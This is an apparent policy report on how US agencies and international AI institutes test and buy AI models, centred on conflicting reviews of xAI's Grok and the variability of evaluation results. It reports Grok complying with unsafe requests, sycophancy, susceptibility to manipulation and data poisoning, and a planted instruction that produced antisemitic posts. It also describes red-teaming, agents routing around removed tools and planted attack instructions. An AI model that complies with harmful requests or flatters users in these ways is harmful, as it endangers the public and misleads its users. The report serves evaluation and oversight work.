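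The federation's other proposal, which would be easier to carry out, is for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. At present, a regional power company can't find out what it would have to do to get early access, or why officials chose a competitor. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing any test questions.

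## One chatbot, several agency reviews

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, makes the chatbot Grok. Between 2024 and 2026, staff at the NSA, GSA and the Defense Department each examined it. Some of them warned against it, but GSA offered it to every federal agency and the Defense Department approved it for classified work.

Much of what outsiders know about these reviews comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources. These sources may be well informed, but people who describe an internal dispute to reporters are often from the losing side. In the table, the questions for the NSA's review, GSA's report and the Defense Department's memos were inferred from the reported findings.

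| Review or decision | Question | Finding | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, November 2024 | How secure are several language models? | Grok raised security concerns that others did not | Parts of the Defense Department avoided Grok |
| Defense AI office, under President Biden | Should the department use Grok? | Untraceable training data, weak safeguards, too little red teaming | The office declined |
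| GSA tests, summer 2025 | Can staff reproduce Grok's offensive answers and find the cause? | Grok 4 was usable within GSA's guidelines | A purchasing agreement in September 2025 |
| GSA internal report, by February 2026 | How does Grok respond to unsafe requests? | It tended to comply when it lacked extra safeguards | The report reached senior officials |
| Defense responsible AI team's memos, by February 2026 | Does Grok meet government standards? | Safety problems and doubts about ethics | The approval went ahead |
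| Defense Department, February 2026 | May the military use Grok in classified systems? | xAI accepted the department's terms | Approval |

### Two early warnings

The NSA reviewed several models together and had concerns about Grok that it did not have about others, such as Anthropic's Claude. But "security concerns" could mean that Grok leaked data, that outsiders could manipulate it or that xAI protected its own systems badly. A defense buyer would need to know which, because the department can run a model that leaks data on an isolated network, but isolation won't help if somebody tampered with the model during training.

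The Defense Department's AI office gave more specific reasons, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. The office said that xAI's training data was hard to trace, that Grok had weak safeguards and did not follow federal standards for responsible AI, and that xAI had done too little red teaming. Most of these complaints concern how xAI worked, so a newer and more capable Grok could still have the same problems.

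In July 2025 the same office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside similar awards to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the administration had changed and xAI had released new models. The office may have seen better evidence, or its leaders may have had different priorities.

### GSA tests Grok, then sells it

That month, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*, GSA had been preparing a purchasing deal with xAI, and Wired's sources believed it fell through because of the messages. xAI apologized and blamed a software update. Somebody had apparently added an instruction telling Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims, and xAI later removed that instruction.

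GSA's AI safety team and agency data scientists then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4. They tried to reproduce the offensive answers, checked for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports, citing a GSA official, that the chief data officer's office had reviewed the results and decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

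The question was sensible but narrow. If a bad instruction had caused the outburst, testers would not expect a repeat once xAI had removed the instruction. They could learn little from a clean result about Grok's other weaknesses, or about whether xAI might add another bad instruction a month later. GSA said it was still monitoring the models and running safety benchmarks.

The agreement, which GSA announced in September, let any agency buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027. The official described tests of Grok 3 and Grok 4 but did not mention Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that might behave differently.

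Before the deal, GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the agency's price list, according to Particle.news' summary of Wired's reporting, *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*. This would have made a bad test result awkward to report, though it doesn't show that the tests were unsound.

An agency could now buy Grok but could not try it on USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* reported that GSA was keeping it off while internal safety tests continued. In early 2026, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the platform, and the logo went up without the model. This looks like decoupling, although leaving the model off may have been the careful choice.

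Meanwhile a GSA team had written a report on Grok's safety failures, concluding that they "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". In other words, without extra safeguards Grok was too willing to do what people told it. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's story, warnings reached GSA's head, Ed Forst, and staff also considered the model sycophantic and easy to manipulate.

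Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates frontier models and had "followed established procedures" with Grok. His reply didn't address what the team found.

### The approval for classified work

At the Defense Department, Matthew Johnson's responsible AI team had sent memos up the chain of command describing Grok's safety problems and questioning whether the model fit government ethics and standards. Johnson left in mid-February 2026, partly because he believed safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources. When the newspaper asked about this, he pointed to a post praising his team for delivering in "impossible situations", without confirming or denying their account.

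Later that month, a defense official confirmed that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems. Until then, Claude had been the only model available there, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The department wanted to use models for "all lawful purposes". xAI accepted those terms, but Anthropic refused and insisted on blocking its models' use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

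Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Wall Street Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board and looked forward to adding Grok to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal. Gregory Allen, who once worked on the department's AI strategy, told the newspaper that he did not think Grok and Claude were equals in all the abilities the military needs.

Soon afterward, GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from its price list because President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. Agencies therefore lost access to the model that had raised fewer concerns in the NSA's review and gained access to the other. In both cases, contract terms and politics seem to have mattered more than test results. Still, the NSA's review was 15 months old, and an official who needed a model without Anthropic's restrictions could not have chosen Claude however well it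 tested.

### Where Grok went next

Public records show few civilian agencies taking up the 42-cent offer. Satter and Alper (2026) found more than 400 AI uses with a named vendor in the 2025 federal inventory. Three involved xAI or Grok, and 234 involved OpenAI's technology. However, agencies could buy Grok under the agreement for only a few months of that year, and the Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory.

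The military was using Grok for more serious work. In June 2026, the Defense Department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, disclosed that Maven, a program that helps find targets, was using Grok. He did so in a sworn statement for a lawsuit over the power supply for xAI's data centers. Air Force Times reported that US forces had used Grok to help hit 2,000 targets in the first four days of combat in Iran. But in the passage quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley credits Maven as a whole with enabling the strikes and separately praises Grok for "greatly increased operational efficiency".

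eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions on its own. Grok might have suggested targets or only summarized paperwork, and these uses need very different tests. Measuring efficiency is also a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, since a program can produce a target list faster but with more mistakes.

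On August 31 the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already had 1.7 million users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's approval for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That approval covers data protection, so it doesn't address GSA's finding that Grok was too compliant. Days earlier, a federal judge had ruled the department's actions against Anthropic illegal, but Claude was still not on the portal.

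### Do the decisions conflict?

GSA's two findings can both be right. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to each of two models with no added safeguards, and one complies with 400 and the other with 40. GSA then adds a filter that stops 95% of the bad answers, leaving 20 from the first model and 2 from the second. If GSA's limit is bad answers to 3% of the requests, both models pass. An official who reads only "passed" and installs the first model without the filter will get a failure rate of 40% on dangerous requests like these.

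Agencies could have disagreed on other points because they tested different versions of Grok. xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 after the NSA's review, so GSA tested a different model from the one the NSA had reviewed. A new version might have fixed the faults, kept them or added others.

Whether a model is suitable also depends on how an agency will use it. Officials found Grok effective at imitating an adversary, which is valuable in war games. A model that refuses to plan an ambush can't play an enemy commander well, so the compliance that worried GSA may have been an advantage here. An agency could reasonably ban Grok from answering the public and still use it to play the enemy in an exercise.

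But success in a war game is weak evidence that a model is fit for Maven, where errors can kill people. The Journal's sources also said that recent government tests had found Grok more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data corrupts what a model learns from. That might produce an unrealistic enemy in a war game, but in a targeting program it could lead analysts toward the wrong building. The reporting doesn't give the rates, so "more susceptible" might mean that an attack works 2% of the time instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 10%.

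The NSA's warning and the approval for classified systems therefore appear to conflict most sharply, because both concern national security work. But the Defense Department may have fixed the problem, kept Grok away from the riskiest uses or knowingly accepted the danger. On March 15, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask what the department had done. She set a deadline of March 30 and requested many of the records that would answer that question (Warren, 2026).

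| What is unclear | Record that would settle it | Did Warren ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA and GSA found | Their reports | Yes, in summary |
| Whether anyone fixed the faults | Results from running the same tests again | In part, by asking how the department had addressed each concern |
| What the Defense Department tested itself | Its test plan and results | Yes, as a description |
| Which version each agency tested, and with which safeguards | The version number and settings in each report | Not directly |
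| Who accepted the remaining risk, and for which uses | A signed decision | Not directly, though she asked for the xAI agreement and the plans for Grok's use |

The signed decision would be especially useful. If an official had written that Grok was too easy to manipulate for targeting but good enough for war games, other agencies could follow or dispute the reasoning.

*The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, by J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, calls on agencies to stop using Grok until someone has done a full review. Branch cites the sexualized images of women and children that Grok produced around the start of 2026. He argues that existing rules already let agencies suspend a system when new evidence changes the risk, and that flaws in other models are no excuse. The images fit GSA's description of a model that complies too readily. But a suspension would achieve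 little unless somebody reran the tests in the meantime and published enough for other agencies to rely on.

### A shared place to try models

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so that agencies would not each have to arrange their own trials. An agency's staff can chat with several companies' models or connect them to their own software. Administrators can see GSA's evaluation data, such as cost, speed and bias, and buy a model they like through the usual federal marketplace. GSA offered the platform to all civilian agencies and the Defense Department, but a person familiar with the launch said that agencies' chief AI officers had not been briefed by the afternoon before (FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*).

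GSA runs three evaluations before listing a model. One checks for unsafe output such as hate speech, another measures how well the model answers questions, and a third uses red teaming. Officials told auditors for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that GSA also repeats a set of performance tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

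The platform's screening seems to have worked with Grok, since GSA's staff kept the model off while they had doubts. But GSA's purchasing side sold it anyway. The platform's list of models is also a poor guide to test results, because Claude was removed from it on the president's orders. An agency would learn more if GSA published the version, test date and scores for every model it had tested, including those not on the platform.

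GSA's officials told GAO that high-impact uses need further testing beyond these general evaluations.

### Help from NIST

In March 2026, GSA and CAISI agreed to work on that gap. CAISI would supply software and advice to help GSA evaluate advanced models, choose benchmarks and interpret the scores. It would also help with hands-on tests in real federal work. GSA announced that the two would write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This was a useful addition to CAISI's work, because its listed focus areas did not include helping agencies test what they buy.

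The hands-on tests may matter more than the checklists. A benchmark could show that a model summarizes case files correctly 95% of the time, but only a trial with caseworkers would show whether they notice the errors in the other 5%, or stop reading the original files.

The announcement set no deadlines, and CAISI has since had other problems, including a small budget and no permanent leader. In August 2026, NIST released a draft guide to AI evaluations and invited public comment, including from procurement specialists. The draft would need more work before an agency's buyer could use it as a checklist, and guidance alone would not provide the hands-on tests.

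Another part of NIST started a program in July, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. It uses data that NIST keeps private, as the face recognition tests do. An organization can submit a dataset and a task, and companies can volunteer models. NIST runs the models, tells the data's owner how the models performed, and publishes the scores on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

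If the program grows to cover such tasks, the food agency could submit its 300 invented applicants and compare many models without showing the cases to any vendor. But the tests would cover only the models, without the agency's instructions and documents. The comparison would include Grok only if xAI volunteered it or someone else was able to submit it.

The program is still very small. The road map from NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, so there are no other models' results to compare. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first tasks, which all involve analyzing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to eventually run hundreds of tests and accept sensitive unclassified data, but the timing depends on its capacity and on who takes part.

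### Putting tests into contracts

Agencies need the right to test AI systems as well as a place to test them. In autumn 2026, GSA issued a standard contract clause for AI, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 while formal rulemaking continued. The clause gives the government the right to evaluate language models for "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must also supply certain documents and testing methods on request, and make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

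The testing documents relate to "unbiased AI principles", which the models agencies buy must follow under an earlier executive order. GSA removed most mentions of these principles after public comments. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but told FedScoop that she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Two agencies could run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether the model failed.

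Grok's antisemitic posts would probably count, and more than 30 advocacy groups had already argued that using the model contradicted the administration's policy on bias. But a test for ideology would not show whether Grok is vulnerable to data poisoning or helps people with dangerous requests. The clause also came too late for GSA's original agreement with xAI, though GSA could include it in a new contract when that agreement ends in March 2027.

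Contract terms are hard to add later. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, wanted AI to help communities plan for disasters. They told GAO that they used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and that they then could not require the vendor to test improvements after the award.

### Lessons that nobody had to record

OMB's April 2025 purchasing guidance, M-25-22, tells agencies to share what they learn from buying AI through an online repository that GSA is to build. It also advises them to test products before awarding a contract, using realistic data that the vendor cannot see. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at GSA, the Defense Department, DHS and Veterans Affairs, and found that none of the four agencies was ready to share lessons systematically. Their policies did not require staff to collect any.

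FEMA staff noticed that a tool for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to make more mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about the problem with dwellings but did not document it, and the agency renewed the service for another year. A FEMA team in another state could have used the same contract without knowing about either weakness. DHS later retired the tool.

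Veterans Affairs dropped software meant to find signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. Staff did not write down what they had learned, though the result was useful and the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. With a shared record, the next buyer could see which tests someone had tried and where the product had failed. Testing would still be necessary, since NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist.

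All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to make collecting lessons compulsory, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Officials at the Defense Department's Maven program, which later used Grok, told GAO that their early contracts lacked the clear requirements needed to hold vendors accountable. They now set performance requirements for models before awarding follow-on contracts, but no department policy had required them to share that lesson.

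## The same test run by several governments

The agencies that examined Grok used different tests on different versions, so outsiders can't tell how much of their disagreement came from the tests. National AI institutes have tried to measure this kind of disagreement. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with CAISI representing the United States. Some member institutes then began giving the same model the same tasks to see where their results differed.

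### Three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia; UK for hacking | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| Tasks | Math, reading, and questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
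| Held constant | The model and the benchmarks | Questions, most settings and the grading guide | A common baseline, with changes made mostly one at a time |
| Main sources of difference | Reading of answers, length limits, prompts | Translation and graders | Choice of benchmark, randomness setting, graders |

Several governments ran the same test in only part of this work. In the 2025 language tests, Singapore ran nearly everything, and the other institutes mostly translated and graded.

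CAISI co-led the first exercise and contributed to the analysis of the second. The US did not take part in the third, although it attended the network's meeting that month, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The hacking tests in that exercise still used a version of one benchmark that CAISI had written, so the other institutes were using CAISI's code without its staff taking part.

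### Prompts and the reading of answers

The first exercise included GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains how the teams found the cause. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's output, which can cut off a response before the model reaches its answer, and the code that picks the final answer out of the text. Such code might look for "18" and reject "$18.00". After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, though the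 model's math ability had not changed.

A smaller gap remained between the UK's 94.8% (± 0.6) and the US's 96.4% (± 0.5). If those ranges are standard errors, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 4% of the time. The UK used different worked examples, which may explain some of the gap.

The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test. It includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. American staff asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time refining detailed instructions and got a score of 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5. The UK gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3.

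Each of these scores could be right for some purpose. An agency that wants to know the most a model can do should refine its prompts, while one testing a public chatbot should use the kind of question the public would ask. But an agency that uses the same benchmark without copying how it was run could get a score nearly ten points away from the one it hoped to reproduce.

### Settings, attempts and tools

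The hacking tests of July 2025 make the causes easier to separate. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK, the EU and Australia tested two models, E and F, as agents on the benchmarks Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). Staff first agreed on a baseline, then varied the settings.

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. When staff raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's results barely changed. This may be because Model F had two other settings that kept it from choosing unlikely words. Two agencies that agree on temperature but overlook those settings could therefore get different results. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, so an agency that read only the summary would think F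 was the sensitive one and adjust the wrong model.

The number of attempts matters because each model had mixed results on about half of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some tries and failing on others. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, two agencies might each run ten attempts and report a "success rate" but calculate it differently. An agency that averages the attempts will record about 30%. An agency that counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds has a 97% chance of recording a success.

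Staff also took away the agents' tool for running Python code, then the tools for typing commands. The models usually found a workaround, such as running Python from the command line, and the removals had no statistically significant effect on success. But without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as much text on Intercode, and Model F used 120 times as much. An agency with a smaller budget might have stopped those runs early and recorded failures.

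New prompts had no significant effect either, unlike in the reading test. That is weak evidence that prompts don't matter for agents, because staff compared only two alternative prompts on two models. The choice of benchmark made the largest difference. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode tasks and about 11% of Cybench tasks, so a hacking score is hard to interpret unless the agency names the test.

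### Translation

Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the February 2025 exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how a small change of wording can change the test. In one, the English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent word meaning "copy". If the model refused in English and helped in Malay, its safeguards would look weaker in Malay even if they were the same.

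A correctly translated prompt can also involve something that is legal in one country and illegal in another. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone violate it no longer worked there.

Testing agents added another difficulty, because members had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks. If someone translated a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and graders might not be able to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. Models resisted some attacks better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models couldn't follow the planted instructions in Farsi, in which case they may become less safe as their Farsi improves.

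### Human and model graders

Agencies often use a second AI model to grade answers because it is faster than people. In February 2025, the grading model's grades differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In the Japanese team's figures for one of the tested models, people judged 81 of 400 answers unacceptable. The grading model flagged only 41 of those 81, and no others. An agency that relied on it would have reported a failure rate of about 10% instead of 20%.

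Across languages, the grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Four Korean human reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on seeing the same answer again.

The human graders in that exercise could see the model's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In July 2025, Singapore hid the verdicts from the human graders, and disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the grading model and the language. But the tasks and models were also different, and the agents' behavior was harder to judge, so hiding the verdicts may explain little of the increase.

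### Sharing a test as code

The UK AI Security Institute released an evaluation harness called Inspect before the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The Defense Innovation Unit later sought the same kind of software from companies. Inspect is open source, so any agency can use it for free and share its own tests as programs. An agency that runs the same program sends identical prompts, makes the same number of attempts, and extracts the answers in the same way. Inspect also logs each exchange, so staff elsewhere can look for mistakes.

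If all three institutes had run the same program in November 2024, they would probably have avoided Singapore's math error. For the February 2025 hacking tests, members agreed on prompts in advance and used Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with speeding up the review. But the UK ran those tests alone, so they don't show whether several agencies using Inspect would have got the same scores.

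Sharing code also spreads its mistakes. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Every agency that runs the uncorrected task gives its agents the same wrong instruction, so their scores may match closely and all be too low. Putting the food agency's 300 chatbot cases into Inspect also wouldn't make them suitable for housing.

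Even if the program is perfect, the agency still has to make some choices. One is which company hosts the model, since hosts may use different settings or compress the model to save memory, which can change its answers. Staff must also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on and how much effort to put into getting its best performance. If a model grades the answers, someone should check a sample of the grades by hand.

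The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), covered these choices in its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document tells evaluators to record the provider, the settings, the number of attempts and the exact version of the code, but it leaves out how to interpret the results. It cites NIST's draft guidance repeatedly, so in this case the borrowing is documented.

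### Separating chance from method

Suppose two agencies each give a chatbot a 100-question test, and it scores 70% at the first and 62% at the second. Before they search for a difference in method, they should ask whether luck could explain the gap. If each agency drew its questions separately from the same large pool, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100) ≈ 0.067,

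or about 6.7 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is only 1.2 times that. Chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 23% of the time, even if the two methods were equivalent.

More questions would make a real gap easier to detect. The table assumes true scores of 70% and 62%, and that the agencies use the usual standard, under which they would announce a difference 5% of the time when none exists.

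| Questions per agency | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 points | 22% |
| 270 | 4.1 points | 50% |
| 550 | 2.8 points | 80% |
| 730 | 2.5 points | 90% |

So the agencies need about 550 questions each for a good chance of detecting an 8-point gap, and more than 8,000 each for a 2-point gap.

If two agencies score the same chatbot at 70% and 62%, they can judge much better whether chance explains the gap when both use the same 100 questions, because neither can get an easier set by luck. Suppose the chatbot's results differed on only ten questions, and it answered nine of them correctly in the first agency's test. If the methods were equivalent, each of the ten would be equally likely to favor either agency, and a split at least that lopsided would happen about 2% of the time, so the agencies should look for a difference in method.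 If the results differed on 40 questions and split 24 to 16, the scores would be the same, but a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 27% of the time. The agencies can distinguish these cases only if they share results for each question as well as the totals.

Repeating the test also helps, since a model may answer the same question differently on another try. But more attempts don't make up for having few questions. The July 2025 tests of fraud and data leaks had 156 tasks per language, with one run for each language and model. One model passed 46% of tasks on average, which gives a standard error of about 4 points for a single language. If the two sets of tasks were independent, chance could easily explain a gap of up to about 11 points between two languages. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behavior than on exact figures.

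NAAIMES recommends using 70% to 80% of a benchmark to refine prompts and only the rest for the final score, so that staff can't tailor their prompts to the scored questions. But this leaves only 20 to 30 scored questions in a 100-question benchmark, and at 25 questions the standard error of a 70% score is about 9 points. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says evaluators with a very large set can use a smaller share for refining. An agency with a small set has a harder choice, because scoring the questions it used for refining can bias the result, while scoring only the rest makes it imprecise.

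### An agency with only the document

The institutes' staff were specialists who could ask one another for help, and in autumn 2024 the three teams met every week. A food assistance office that ran the math test from a written description and got a score of 89.9% would have had nothing to compare it with and little reason to doubt it. The exercise shows that even an expert team can make such an error, but not how often an ordinary agency would, because no team had to work alone from written instructions.

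The institutes also had no launch that depended on the results, so nobody had to cancel a contract or explain a delay to a minister after a bad score. They said the results of the February 2025 tests should not be read as a judgment on whether any system was safe to release. In the first two exercises, they used models that anyone can download, so they could all test the same one. An agency usually tests a vendor's online product, which the vendor may update between one agency's test and the next.

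Smaller joint tests have continued. For example, Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data in customer service and office work, as described in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. After a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, members planned to agree on more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

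A trial closer to how ordinary agencies share tests would give several of them the same Inspect program, the same guidance and the same chatbot, which the vendor would agree not to change. The agencies would have no contact with the people who wrote the test or with one another. Researchers could then compare the agencies' scores question by question and ask each agency whether it would launch the chatbot.

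## Studies of what mandatory standards change

None of the AI cases so far has a proper comparison group. Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems around OMB's deadline, but nobody can say what it would have done without the deadline. Hospitals and computer security teams have been adopting standard practices for much longer, and researchers have counted the deaths, data breaches and insurance claims that followed.

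### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and introduce themselves by name.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to a rural district in Tanzania. They followed several hundred consecutive patients at each hospital, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then followed several hundred more in the same operating rooms. Deaths fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

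That is roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after. The overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in high-income countries was not statistically significant. The study also had no comparison hospitals without the checklist, so anything else that changed in those months could have helped. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study, although the results held whether or not an observer was in the room.

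The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff were already doing all six for 94% of patients, and that share did not change. Complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Perhaps the new briefings helped people work together, or perhaps the cause had nothing to do with the checklist. If the briefings were the cause, a hospital that copied only the six steps would have left out what reduced complications.

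### The same checklist in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked hospitals when they had started using it. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period ending three months before that date with one beginning three months after it.

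Across more than 215,000 operations, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 onward.

The data are compatible with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. They rule out the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals, but they don't prove that the checklist did nothing, because a modest benefit is still possible. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. A study of this size had only about a 40% chance of detecting so small an effect.

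Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, made a similar point about sample size. Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, also argued that three months was too soon and that many teams were probably not using the checklist at all. He compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. The patient safety expert Lucian Leape agreed that the likely reason for the failure was that teams had not really used it, in an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

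Ontario did not require team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used an educational program or other special effort. Gawande's complaint that the province provided no team training therefore needs some qualification, though the quality of those programs is unknown.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that their critics blamed poor implementation and hardly considered that the checklist itself might have little effect. Hospitals already had to do many of the listed checks. Earlier estimates also suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery, so a halving of those deaths is hard to believe.

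### Scotland and South Carolina

Later studies covered more time or had better comparisons.

| Place | How hospitals adopted the checklist | Comparison | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | Pilot sites, with training and visits from researchers | Same operating rooms, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | Required to report use, with no required team training | Same hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% |
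| Scotland | Mandatory, with training and local leaders | Earlier trend, and patients who had no operation | 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014 |
| South Carolina | Voluntary, with coaching | Hospitals that did not complete the program | 3.38% to 2.84%, against 3.50% to 3.71% elsewhere |

The rates in different rows cannot be compared because the patients differ. Most of Ontario's operations were outpatient procedures, which few people die from, while South Carolina's figures cover only inpatients.

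Scotland introduced the surgical checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety program. Nurses or doctors led the work locally, hospitals could make small changes to suit their specialties, and charts in the operating suites showed how often each team used the list. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, analyzed 6.8 million hospital admissions that involved an operation. The death rate had barely changed before 2008, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year during the introduction, and then fell more slowly. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 0.72% in 2014. The actual rate was 0.46%, about 37% lower.

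Death rates did not improve among patients who had no operation, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. Better surgical techniques could still explain the pattern, and Ramsay and colleagues accept that they cannot establish the cause. They also did not measure how well teams used the checklist.

Ontario's result looks closer to Scotland's when expressed as a yearly rate. The midpoints of its two study periods were nine months apart, so a drop of 0.06 points is equivalent to about 0.08 points a year, close to Scotland's rate. The patients differ too much for an exact comparison, and deaths in Ontario may already have been falling. But Urbach and colleagues measured only the first six months, so a slow improvement could have continued afterward.

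In South Carolina, hospitals could volunteer for a twelve-step program in which they adapted the surgical safety checklist, tried it on a small scale and arranged coaching for their teams, according to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the 14 hospitals that completed the program with 44 others between 2010 and 2013. The death rate after surgery fell by 0.54 percentage points in the hospitals that completed the program and rose by 0.21 points in the others. The 0.75-point difference is about 22% of the starting rate in the hospitals that completed the program.

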